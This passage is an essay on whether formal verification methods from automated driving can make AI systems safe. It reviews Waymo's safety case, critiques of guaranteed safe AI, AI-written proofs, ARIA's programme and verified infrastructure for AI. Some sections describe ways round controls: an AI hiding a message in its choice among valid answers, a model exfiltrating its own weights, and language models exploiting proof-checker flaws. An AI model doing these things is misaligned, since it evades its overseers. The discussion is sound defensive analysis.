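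On the scales in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio co-wrote, this kind of learned world model is at level 2, or level 4 if it passes additional checks. The Predictor's accuracy is asymptotic in data and computation, which resembles level 6 for the verifier, below the required level 8. The bound on dangerous Predictors would be stronger evidence if anyone could assign values to its terms. The Predictor proposal includes a way to test the bound, which is to train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it, so this part of the safety case relies on the kind of evidence that GS AI was meant to replace.

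## The case that the guarantees do not carry over

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from automated driving. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson treats it as an excellent test of what formal verification can do for AI in the physical world, because the cars rely heavily on machine learning, lives depend on them, and companies have invested heavily in them. They still ship without a proof that they will not crash. Dickson adds that proofs of safe physical behaviour would be so valuable that several examples would come to mind if they were remotely practical, but none do. Proofs about DNA synthesisers or chatbots should be even further off, because the effects of those systems are much harder to model than traffic.

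Dickson does not dispute proofs about software. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that part of its landing computer had no design errors for any permitted input. That guarantee did not extend to the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk. The basic RSS proof is similarly limited because it assumes that the output of the car's perception network is correct.

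### What a robotaxi's safety case rests on

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reviews twelve criteria before any major change to the software, the vehicle or the service area, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). The company aims to show "absence of unreasonable risk", the current definition of safety in industry standards and regulation. The review contributes to a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough to drive without a human.

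*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's criteria, some of which cover cybersecurity, hardware hazards, and tests of individual requirements. Others cover how the car is expected to drive. To predict collisions per million miles, Waymo's engineers combine collisions and near misses from past driving with simulated variants of them, then compare the predicted rate with that of human drivers. They also set targets for how often the car may stop where it shouldn't.

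Waymo's engineers use simulation to compare new driving software with a model of a sober, attentive driver in conflicts that another road user starts. A scenario counts in the software's favor if the software avoids the collision or reduces injuries better than the model driver does, and against it otherwise. Each group of scenarios has its own pass mark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) adds that engineers choose the scenarios for a particular operational design domain and report how that domain differs from earlier ones.

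Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently combine the risks from all these sources into a single number. Waymo therefore has no sound bound on its cars' total risk, let alone a proof that they won't crash. People at the company weigh the separate results and decide, but the paper does not give the pass marks for those results.

Crash statistics provide a check on those predictions after release. Waymo's latest update (2026), published in September, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June. The table gives Waymo's crash rates per million miles.

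| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes the rate is uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 0.03 crashes per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate.

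The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas on the same types of road, excluding freeways, so it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo weights the human rates towards the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to correct for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

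An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, found a smaller difference on a broader measure. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used the crash reports that companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and crashes that a person would not typically report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

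The record also has limits that more careful counting can't remove. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone. It also pools all its software releases, so the rates describe past versions of the car as well as the current one. Waymo leaves the claim that the car is "safe enough" to the safety case, and does not use these rates to make it.

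Dickson's premise therefore holds, but his inference from it is weaker. Waymo deployed its cars with a safety case built from tests, simulation and judgement, so the lack of a proof may partly be because nobody required one. Waymo's record also supports sceptics of proof less than it seems to, because crashes are easy to count and the human crash rate is known. A language-model agent has no obvious equivalent of the mile, and there is no comparable record of how often people cause harm in the same tasks. Waymo could also learn from three serious crashes and keep operating, but that approach cannot measure the risk of a failure that must not happen even once.

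### Design, need and cautious models

Steve Omohundro, whose work with Tegmark was one of Dickson's targets, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argues that engineers don't need a procedure that can verify every possible program, because they can design a system so that its safety has a proof. He also expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, which would make proofs more necessary, and better AI provers, which would make proofs easier to produce. Past neglect of formal methods would then be weak evidence about their future use.

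Driving supports the point about design. Hasuo's rules work because engineers wrap an unverifiable controller in a layer simple enough to reason about. The point about need is weaker, since a greater need for a proof does not make one possible.

Omohundro goes further and argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. A driverless fleet that has no such proof, yet injures far fewer people than human drivers do, counts against this as a general rule. The claim is more plausible for a system under attack by an AI that searches for every weakness, and crash rates do not measure how well a system withstands such an attack.

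Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disputes Dickson's claim that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Ammann, who co-wrote the GS AI proposal, says the choice between certainty and mere estimates is a false one, because one can also prove a bound on the probability of failure, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats.

The world model behind the bound need not be exact either, since it can be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, whatever its exact value. Ammann argues that such a model also needs much less of the data about starting conditions that Dickson considers unobtainable for most AI threats.

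One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous models of this kind are feasible. A model is vacuous if it allows for so much that nothing useful follows from it. In car-following, cautious assumptions can still be practical. If the rule assumed the front car could stop dead, the 43 m gap at 20 m/s would grow to 68 m, which is inconvenient but leaves the road usable. An equally cautious rule for a chatbot would assume that a reader might do anything with an answer, and hardly any answer would pass.

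Dickson also expects any guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that a short period can be enough if a simpler backup controller is available. At each step, the verifier only has to show that the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover for perhaps the next two steps. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. RSS works in much the same way, since a car that keeps its distance can always brake safely. Ammann's reply therefore answers Dickson's objection only for systems with a dependable backup.

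### Whether the proof describes this machine

Dickson asks how someone buying a DNA synthesiser that had been proved safe could know that the proof describes the actual machine. Its circuits might differ from the design because of a manufacturing defect or a deliberate backdoor. To check, an inspector would need the full specifications and might have to take the machine apart, and that much access would create its own security risks. The problem is worse for an online chatbot, because users can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require intensive, continuous physical inspection, contrary to the advocates' hope that parties who don't trust each other could check them independently.

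Ammann proposes to attach proofs to systems by cryptographic authentication, using special hardware. In outline, a chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it, and a user compares this fingerprint with the one in the proof. Changing even one number in a model would change its fingerprint, so the method works well against substituted software. However, it relies on the chip, and Ammann accepts that people must still be confident that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Omohundro likewise says that defence against physical attack would need models of the device and proofs beyond today's common practice. Dickson's conclusion therefore still holds in a reduced form, with inspectors concentrating on chips instead of whole systems.

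Cars have the same problem in a milder form. Worn brakes can make the RSS braking assumption false for one car even though the theorem remains true. Waymo approves a specified configuration of hardware and software, so it is clear which system its evidence covers, but outsiders must trust the company to deploy that configuration. Crash statistics come from the cars themselves, so they can reflect a defect that appears in no design document, but only after it has caused crashes.

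### Better provers and the timing argument

Advocates expect AI to do much of the verification. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proving, but thought the hardest steps came earlier, in writing the world model and the specification. Experts have spent something like millions of hours on physics, biology and related fields without producing the kind of models that GS AI needs. An artificial general intelligence would at first be comparable to a human expert, so Dickson doubts that even a great many of them would produce such models quickly. Only a superintelligence might, and its help would come too late to protect anyone from it.

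Ammann expects useful help much sooner from AI assistants that work on formal models the way coding assistants work on programs. An assistant could draft part of a model, suggest changes, or look for consequences that would surprise the human expert and so expose a mistake. Ammann pointed to early systems of this kind and to rapid progress in automated theorem proving. Success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics in formal language, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

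Omohundro repeated a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which now looks cautious. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher.

This evidence concerns the half of the argument where Dickson already expected progress. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had settled what each term means, and no measurement could make the statement false. With a world model, a prover can derive the 43 m gap from the assumption that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but someone has to test brakes to find out whether that assumption is true.

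The Fermat proof weakens one step in Dickson's reasoning. Dozens of agents working together finished a large intellectual task in days, so adding experts may help more than Dickson allowed. Modelling should speed up where the delay comes from reasoning, such as finding contradictions between parts of a model, but will speed up less where it comes from experiments on living cells or observations of how people behave.

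Models are also harder to check than proofs, because a short program can reject a false proof from any source but not a false account of how a virus spreads. Ammann therefore opposes fully automated modelling, in which a mistaken or scheming AI could corrupt the model, and wants human experts to be able to audit the result. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that human reading speed limits how fast AI can help. Dickson's claim about modelling remains unproved, but progress in mathematics has not refuted it.

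### Weights, DNA and verified tools

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is harder to dismiss as an outsider to verification, having maintained Hypothesis, a program-testing library with about a million users. A programmer states a property that should always hold, and Hypothesis generates inputs to try to break it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds recommends formal methods as part of a portfolio but objects to over-claiming, and finds each of three ways in which verification might make AI safe insufficient.

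One approach is to verify the model itself. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that simplifies the problem by treating the parameters as exact real numbers may not apply to the program that actually runs. In a common 32-bit format, for instance, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. Omohundro agrees that proofs about the networks behind current language models are unlikely to be practical. He says this is why he and Tegmark put a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world to check a proof about each proposed action.

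Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model in designs of this kind only moves the problem, because the developer must now convince people that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Ammann repeats the GS AI paper's reply that a world model at least makes assumptions explicit. Both can be right, since writing an assumption down helps people find errors in it but does not supply the missing knowledge.

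DNA synthesis shows how much of the knowledge needed for a safety proof can be missing. Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as asking for a machine that proves each sequence safe for humans, and estimates that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro says they meant something much simpler. For example, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would ensure that no AI could get the machine to make anything else. It is realistic to prove that the machine makes only the listed sequences, but that proof would not show that the sequences are safe, which would still depend on the board.

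Ammann defends a more ambitious version. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, one would model whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This does not require simulating a whole body. The test is deliberately cautious, and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits that a full system is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin would need a different test.

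The remaining proposal is to use AI to build verified software tools instead of deploying generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools but thinks the substitution would be uncompetitive. Explicit software is unlikely to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers would keep using learned systems for those tasks, and the risks would remain.

Hatfield-Dodds also considers the substitution unstable, because a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent. Someone can ask the tool which action would be best, have it answer in commands for a robot, and run it in a loop.

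Omohundro answers that nobody has to give up machine learning. A powerful AI could accept only formally stated problems and return each solution with a proof that it meets the specification. This keeps the learned system's abilities, but only for problems that someone can state formally. Omohundro would prevent the loop by enforcing controls on the hardware that AI runs on, with proofs to make the enforcing hardware trustworthy. He admits that this is easier if dangerous AI needs enormous data centres than if it runs on a phone.

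An AI confined in this way might still do harm through its choice among correct solutions. If 1,024 solutions would all pass, the AI's choice can encode a 10-bit hidden message, and a longer series of answers can encode much more. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, one could instead limit how much information the choice contains. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable answer, so requiring uniqueness suits a narrow set of tasks.

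Ammann accepts that GS AI is generally narrow in scope. It is meant for fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to specify safety formally. Many narrow applications might still add up to wide coverage. In another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify if AI were limited to tasks with formally verifiable solutions. Ammann's reply to the critics lists promising fields but gives no such estimate.

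## The case for verifying only the bounded parts

Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is narrow in scope, which leaves room for a middle position in which verification methods transfer wherever a general-purpose AI deals with something that has a clear specification, but not to the AI's behaviour as a whole. Nobody can write a formula for "a helpful and harmless assistant". But if someone asks that assistant for a file-compression program, the main requirement fits on one line: compressing and then decompressing any file must return the original. A proof of this property covers every possible file and is equally valid whether a person or a language model wrote the program.

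There are three things to verify in this example. One is the neural network, with its billions of parameters. Another is its output, which may be code, a design or a plan. The third is the surrounding software and hardware, such as the program that passes users' requests to the network and the firewall that limits what the network can send out.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on the Shonan workshop and recommends choosing among such targets by how tractable a proof is. It does not rule out proofs about neural networks, but it recommends focusing on proofs that contribute directly to the argument that the whole system is safe.

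### What network verifiers prove

A network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition. A common condition is robustness. For example, the verifier might show that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1% in one photograph of a stop sign never changes the network's answer.

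A network with two neurons can illustrate the method. The input x is between −1 and 1, the neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. The specification is y ≤ 1.5. Bound propagation tracks the range of each value through the network. Each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the specification because it ignores the fact that the two neurons can't both reach 1 for the same x. Branch and bound then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is at least 0, the second neuron gives 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and y is again at most 1. Both cases meet the specification, which completes the proof. The verifier β-CROWN combines these two techniques, with more refined bounds.

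Splitting also explains why large networks are hard to verify. Each neuron whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons can produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Tight bounds make most splits unnecessary, but the bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer.

Other tools analyze a controller's behavior over time. Researchers have used one of them, reachability analysis, to verify safety properties of an emergency-braking system whose controller learned by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). The analysis starts from a range of distances and speeds and, at each time step, computes a region that is certain to contain every state the car could be in. If none of these regions includes a distance of zero, the car cannot collide from any of the starting states. This proof covers the controller, which RSS treats as a black box, but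 it still depends on a model of how the car responds to its brakes.

Language models are far too large for these tools to verify. A braking controller turns a few measurements into one command, whereas even a small language model has a few billion parameters, as Hatfield-Dodds pointed out. Faster verifiers would not solve the problem of deciding what to prove. Changing an image's brightness by 1% doesn't affect whether it shows a stop sign, but adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning and so change the right answer. A perfectly robust model could also give the same harmful answer to every rewording of a question.

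### The falling price of verified software

Code is a much better target because a program has a precise meaning. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). Its developers proved that the C code does what its specification requires. This took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, more work than most projects could take on.

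The US defence research agency DARPA tested how well such proofs protect against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Researchers proved properties of a quadcopter's flight software, and DARPA then had expert teams try to hack it. Defense One (2025) reports that the teams failed, and calls the software "unbreakable". This overstates the evidence, since a proof rules out only the attacks its specification and assumptions cover. The proofs also concerned hacking, so they do not show that the quadcopter will avoid collisions.

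In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would make formal verification cheaper, because a model can try again if the proof checker rejects its proof. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

The prediction soon looked right. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist in formal methods worked with a fleet of AI agents, under machine verification, on the kind of project that used to take expert teams years. Its author found the checker essential to productivity because development at AI speed would not have been usable without it. The author does not claim that other people would get the same result, and someone without training in formal methods might well not.

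Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration, from October 2026, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a formal property. Claude then wrote a proof of each property, and the proof checker Rocq checked it.

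EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 entry points, a proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. Fuzzing could never try all of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits. While building the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

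The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, with far less effort than the 20 person-years spent on seL4. But most of the library proofs only exclude crashes and similar errors, while the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does. A library that returns the wrong answer would pass unless the original test contained an assertion that catches the mistake.

Claude also produced a few proofs more like seL4's. One shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, matches the published standard. For another, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. These tests were useful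 despite the proof because the proof relates the new interpreter to a written account of CPython's behaviour, and checking that account requires running CPython itself.

### What a software proof takes for granted

The 239 proofs cover a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They leave out errors caused by running several threads at once, loading shared code at startup, or hardware faults. EconoTimes adds that they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude failed to prove some of the targets. It had to repair others first, and for those the guarantee applies only to the repaired version.

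Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published. Both projects work on compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

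That still leaves a lot to trust, including the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux, either of which could be wrong (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to state which properties of which program they have proved. Even seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert had bugs after years of expert review, and AI has since produced far more proofs than reviewers can read.

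In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing an implementation of zlib written and verified in Lean, and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

Worn brakes create the same difficulty for RSS. But software has an advantage that models of other drivers lack, because engineers can run a model of a processor against the actual chip millions of times and compare every result, as Anthropic's team did with the two Python interpreters.

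### ARIA's change of course

The UK agency ARIA has been trying out guaranteed safe AI in its Safeguarded AI programme since 2024, first under Dalrymple and now under Ammann. ARIA originally wanted to show frontier AI doing economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, with a verified gatekeeper checking its outputs. It hoped success would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

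In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. It had set aside £18 million for a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so general-purpose models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. ARIA moved the money to the tools themselves, an open-source kit for writing formal models and specifications and checking proofs about them.

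In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason. An international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees urgent need and unusually good prospects. HACMS had shown that the approach could work, since components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Physical control systems in energy, transport and medical devices come later, as the tools mature.

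Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as the first product. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data along dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet, where AI helps more people mount sophisticated attacks. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner because AI might change society earlier than expected, and work on information technology gives faster feedback than work on physical systems.

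None of these reasons involves a failed proof about a physical system, so the change does not refute the 2024 aim. Better general-purpose models help a plan that relies on AI to write proofs. Still, when ARIA needed results quickly, it chose the field with the most precise specifications and the most exact models, as the middle position would recommend. The political setback may matter more to the original plan than any technical one, because a gatekeeper offers no protection from developers who decline to use it.

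The physical part of the programme depends partly on avoiding the scale problem in network verification. Ammann accepts that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. The alternative is a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For example, suppose a cruise control halves the gap between actual and desired speed every second. The square of that gap then falls to a quarter of its value every second, whatever the starting speed, so the car must settle at the desired speed. The squared gap is the certificate, and checking that it keeps falling doesn't require tracing every possible journey.

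For a complicated system, an AI would find the certificate by training another neural network, and a small trusted program would check it. The thesis pairs this with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, as in driving. Certificates for a real grid would be strong evidence that the methods extend to learned components in the physical world. The programme runs until the end of 2027, which leaves little time to produce them.

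### Securing the systems that AI runs on

Proofs about the software and hardware around a language model do not require understanding the model itself. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving examined this approach in a June 2026 expert survey for the research organisation RAND. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes their question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

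Keystone, an ARIA-funded project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, is trying to build part of that infrastructure. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that Keystone targets inference serving, the software that receives users' requests, runs a language model on them and returns the answers. One graphics processor may handle requests from several customers at once, so a fault could expose one customer's queries to another. A fault that only stopped the service could also be serious, because businesses and governments now use language models routinely.

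Isolation between customers is a good subject for a proof because its specification does not refer to what the text means. Roughly, the answer one customer receives must not depend on what another customer asks. The proof would not show whether the answer is true or harmful.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests guarantees for the systems around AI agents. Verified network equipment could limit how much data an agent uploads. Verified programming environments could keep agents that share a system from crossing the boundaries between their components, and verified logging could ensure that the record of their actions is complete and unaltered.

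The upload limit shows both the strength and the weakness of such guarantees. Suppose a model's parameters fill a terabyte and the network allows at most a gigabyte of uploads a day. Stealing the whole model would then take at least 1,000 days, however skilled the thief, even if the thief is the model itself. But a gigabyte has room for millions of stolen passwords, so the limit protects well against theft of the model and hardly at all against small, damaging messages. A complete log has a similar weakness, since someone still has to recognise the harmful entry among the harmless ones.

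RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a fuller design for facilities meant to protect trained models from the most capable state attackers. The design divides each facility into zones, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols for communication between zones. The background note for Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods could provide "guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

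These are mostly plans, and the evidence for them is weaker than for the verified libraries. They are plausible because engineers already know how to produce the kind of proof these plans require. The software that serves a language model is ordinary software, even if the model itself may be unusual.

### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

A proof about a program doesn't show what the AI that wrote it intends or what else that AI does. An agent could deliver a verified library and later attack someone's server. The library itself could also be harmful, since a program proven never to crash could still copy every file it reads to a criminal's computer.

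Supporters of the middle position reply that the author's intentions don't matter to someone who only wants to use the library. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects on this point: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out that a false proof fails the check whoever wrote it. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than an ordinary test suite. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only those cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

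The reply is convincing about the library if the checker is sound and the specification covers everything the user cares about. Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model exploited a flaw in the checker, and that a separate tool for validating such proofs is becoming standard. These flaws are at least repairable, because a checker is a small program that many people examine.

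The reply helps much less with the agent's other actions. For those, a user has to rely on controls outside the agent, such as upload limits, isolation and rules that software enforces on each action. The quality of the rules limits how well these controls work.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the harder part becomes writing the specification, which means choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They discuss a developer at Anthropic who had a Claude model formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not establish whether the code is correct.

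Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them. The thesis lists as an open question how much help AI can give if it is not reasonably aligned and reliable. This question matters more if AI also drafts the specifications, because a misaligned or unreliable model could propose one that looks complete but has gaps. The one-line requirement for a compression program has such a gap, because a program that leaves every file unchanged meets it without compressing anything. Adding "and the result must be smaller" does not fix the requirement, because no program can shrink every file and still recover them all.

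## Can safe behaviour be specified for open-ended tasks?

A verifier can only check a requirement that someone has written down precisely. The rule for following another car fits on one line, but most traffic hazards are much harder to specify. How engineers handle those hazards helps show what an equivalent specification for a chatbot would need.

### From English to a formula

ISO 34502 describes 24 highway hazard scenarios in English, one for each combination of road type (main road, merge zone or departure zone), manoeuvre by the tested car (keeping its lane or changing it) and manoeuvre by another car (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating). The National Institute of Informatics gives "forcible lane change" as an example of a phrase that people can interpret in different ways.

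Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, carried out the ERATO project's translation of these scenarios into signal temporal logic (STL), which can express requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed. STL adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic:

- G_[0,t] φ means that φ is true throughout the next t seconds;
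- F φ means that φ is true now or at some later moment, and F_[0,t] φ that this happens within t seconds;
- φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true.

In the first scenario, the tested car keeps its lane on the main road and another car cuts in dangerously. With shortened names, the formula is

G_[0,s] ¬tooClose ∧ mainRoad ∧ (keepsLane U danger) ∧ ¬sameLane ∧ F(danger ∧ F_[0,d] (sameLane ∧ ahead))

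where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The cars are "tooClose" when the gaps between them, lengthways and sideways, are both below the RSS safe distances, and "danger" means that they stay too close for d seconds. The cars must therefore start in different lanes and keep a safe distance for the first s seconds. The tested car keeps its lane until danger arises, and within d seconds of that moment the other car is ahead of it in the same lane.

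The team's early formulas left out the opening clause, which looks redundant. Without it, most of the formulas were trivially true for some recordings, because φ U ψ is true immediately if ψ is already true. A recording that began with two cars too close together therefore matched "accelerates until danger" even if nobody had accelerated.

The translation also exposed a problem with the word "acceleration". ISO 34502 uses it for a difference in speed between the two cars, so a car ahead that brakes while still moving faster than the tested car does not count as decelerating. In drone recordings of German highways, the team had found 32,398 pairs of cars that went from safety into danger. Formulas using this strict reading matched 74.2% of the pairs. Also counting cars that were actually speeding up or braking raised the match to 93.5%, and a looser definition of "ahead" raised it further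 to 96.1%. These percentages measure how well the scenarios cover danger as the team defined it, so they don't show whether that definition is right.

Researchers have defined the same driving manoeuvres differently. Depending on the definition, the same highway recordings contain 144, 1,017, 7,219 or 9,364 cut-ins. Each definition is precise enough for a computer to apply without error, but they do not describe the same thing.

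### Rules that conflict

A car sometimes has to break one rule to keep another. The GS AI proposal's driving example handles this with a rulebook, a ranked set of rules that scores how badly each possible outcome violates each rule. A score of zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still slows down as much as possible. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed the format at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

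One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Suppose a car is too close to an obstacle to stop, but could swerve across a double line into an empty lane. "Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", so the car swerves.

Censi and colleagues then put an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so that both choices end in a collision. They prioritise avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, so it hits the obstacle. The mathematics is unchanged, but the ranking now includes a contestable judgement about blame. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulations to set such priorities after public debate.

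In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving objectives. These allow more than 10^35 orderings, so the researchers sorted the objectives into groups and ranked the groups. The resulting rulebook matched 80.9% of people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. This is close to the best one could expect, since the median annotator agreed with the combined human preference only about 84% of the time.

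Some of the remaining mismatches reflected real disagreement between the rulebook and people's judgements. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the rule about staying on the correct side of the road applied to the centre of the car instead of the whole car, the preferred trajectory changed for 69 pairs.

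Driving law also has many vague terms. The United Nations forum on vehicle regulations wants automated cars to cause no injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Engineers settle such terms by agreeing on numbers. Reimann and colleagues chose their RSS parameters to match a German rule of thumb, under which a safe gap in metres is half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 m and their formula about 48 m. The rulebook in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) requires a car passing a cyclist to leave a gap of 1.5 m plus an amount that grows with speed, with the total multiplied by a strictness factor of 1.25.

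Someone could defend a different number in each case, but each number is a distance, which anybody can measure, and a cautious choice only takes up some road space.

### Trying to formalise "never give harmful advice"

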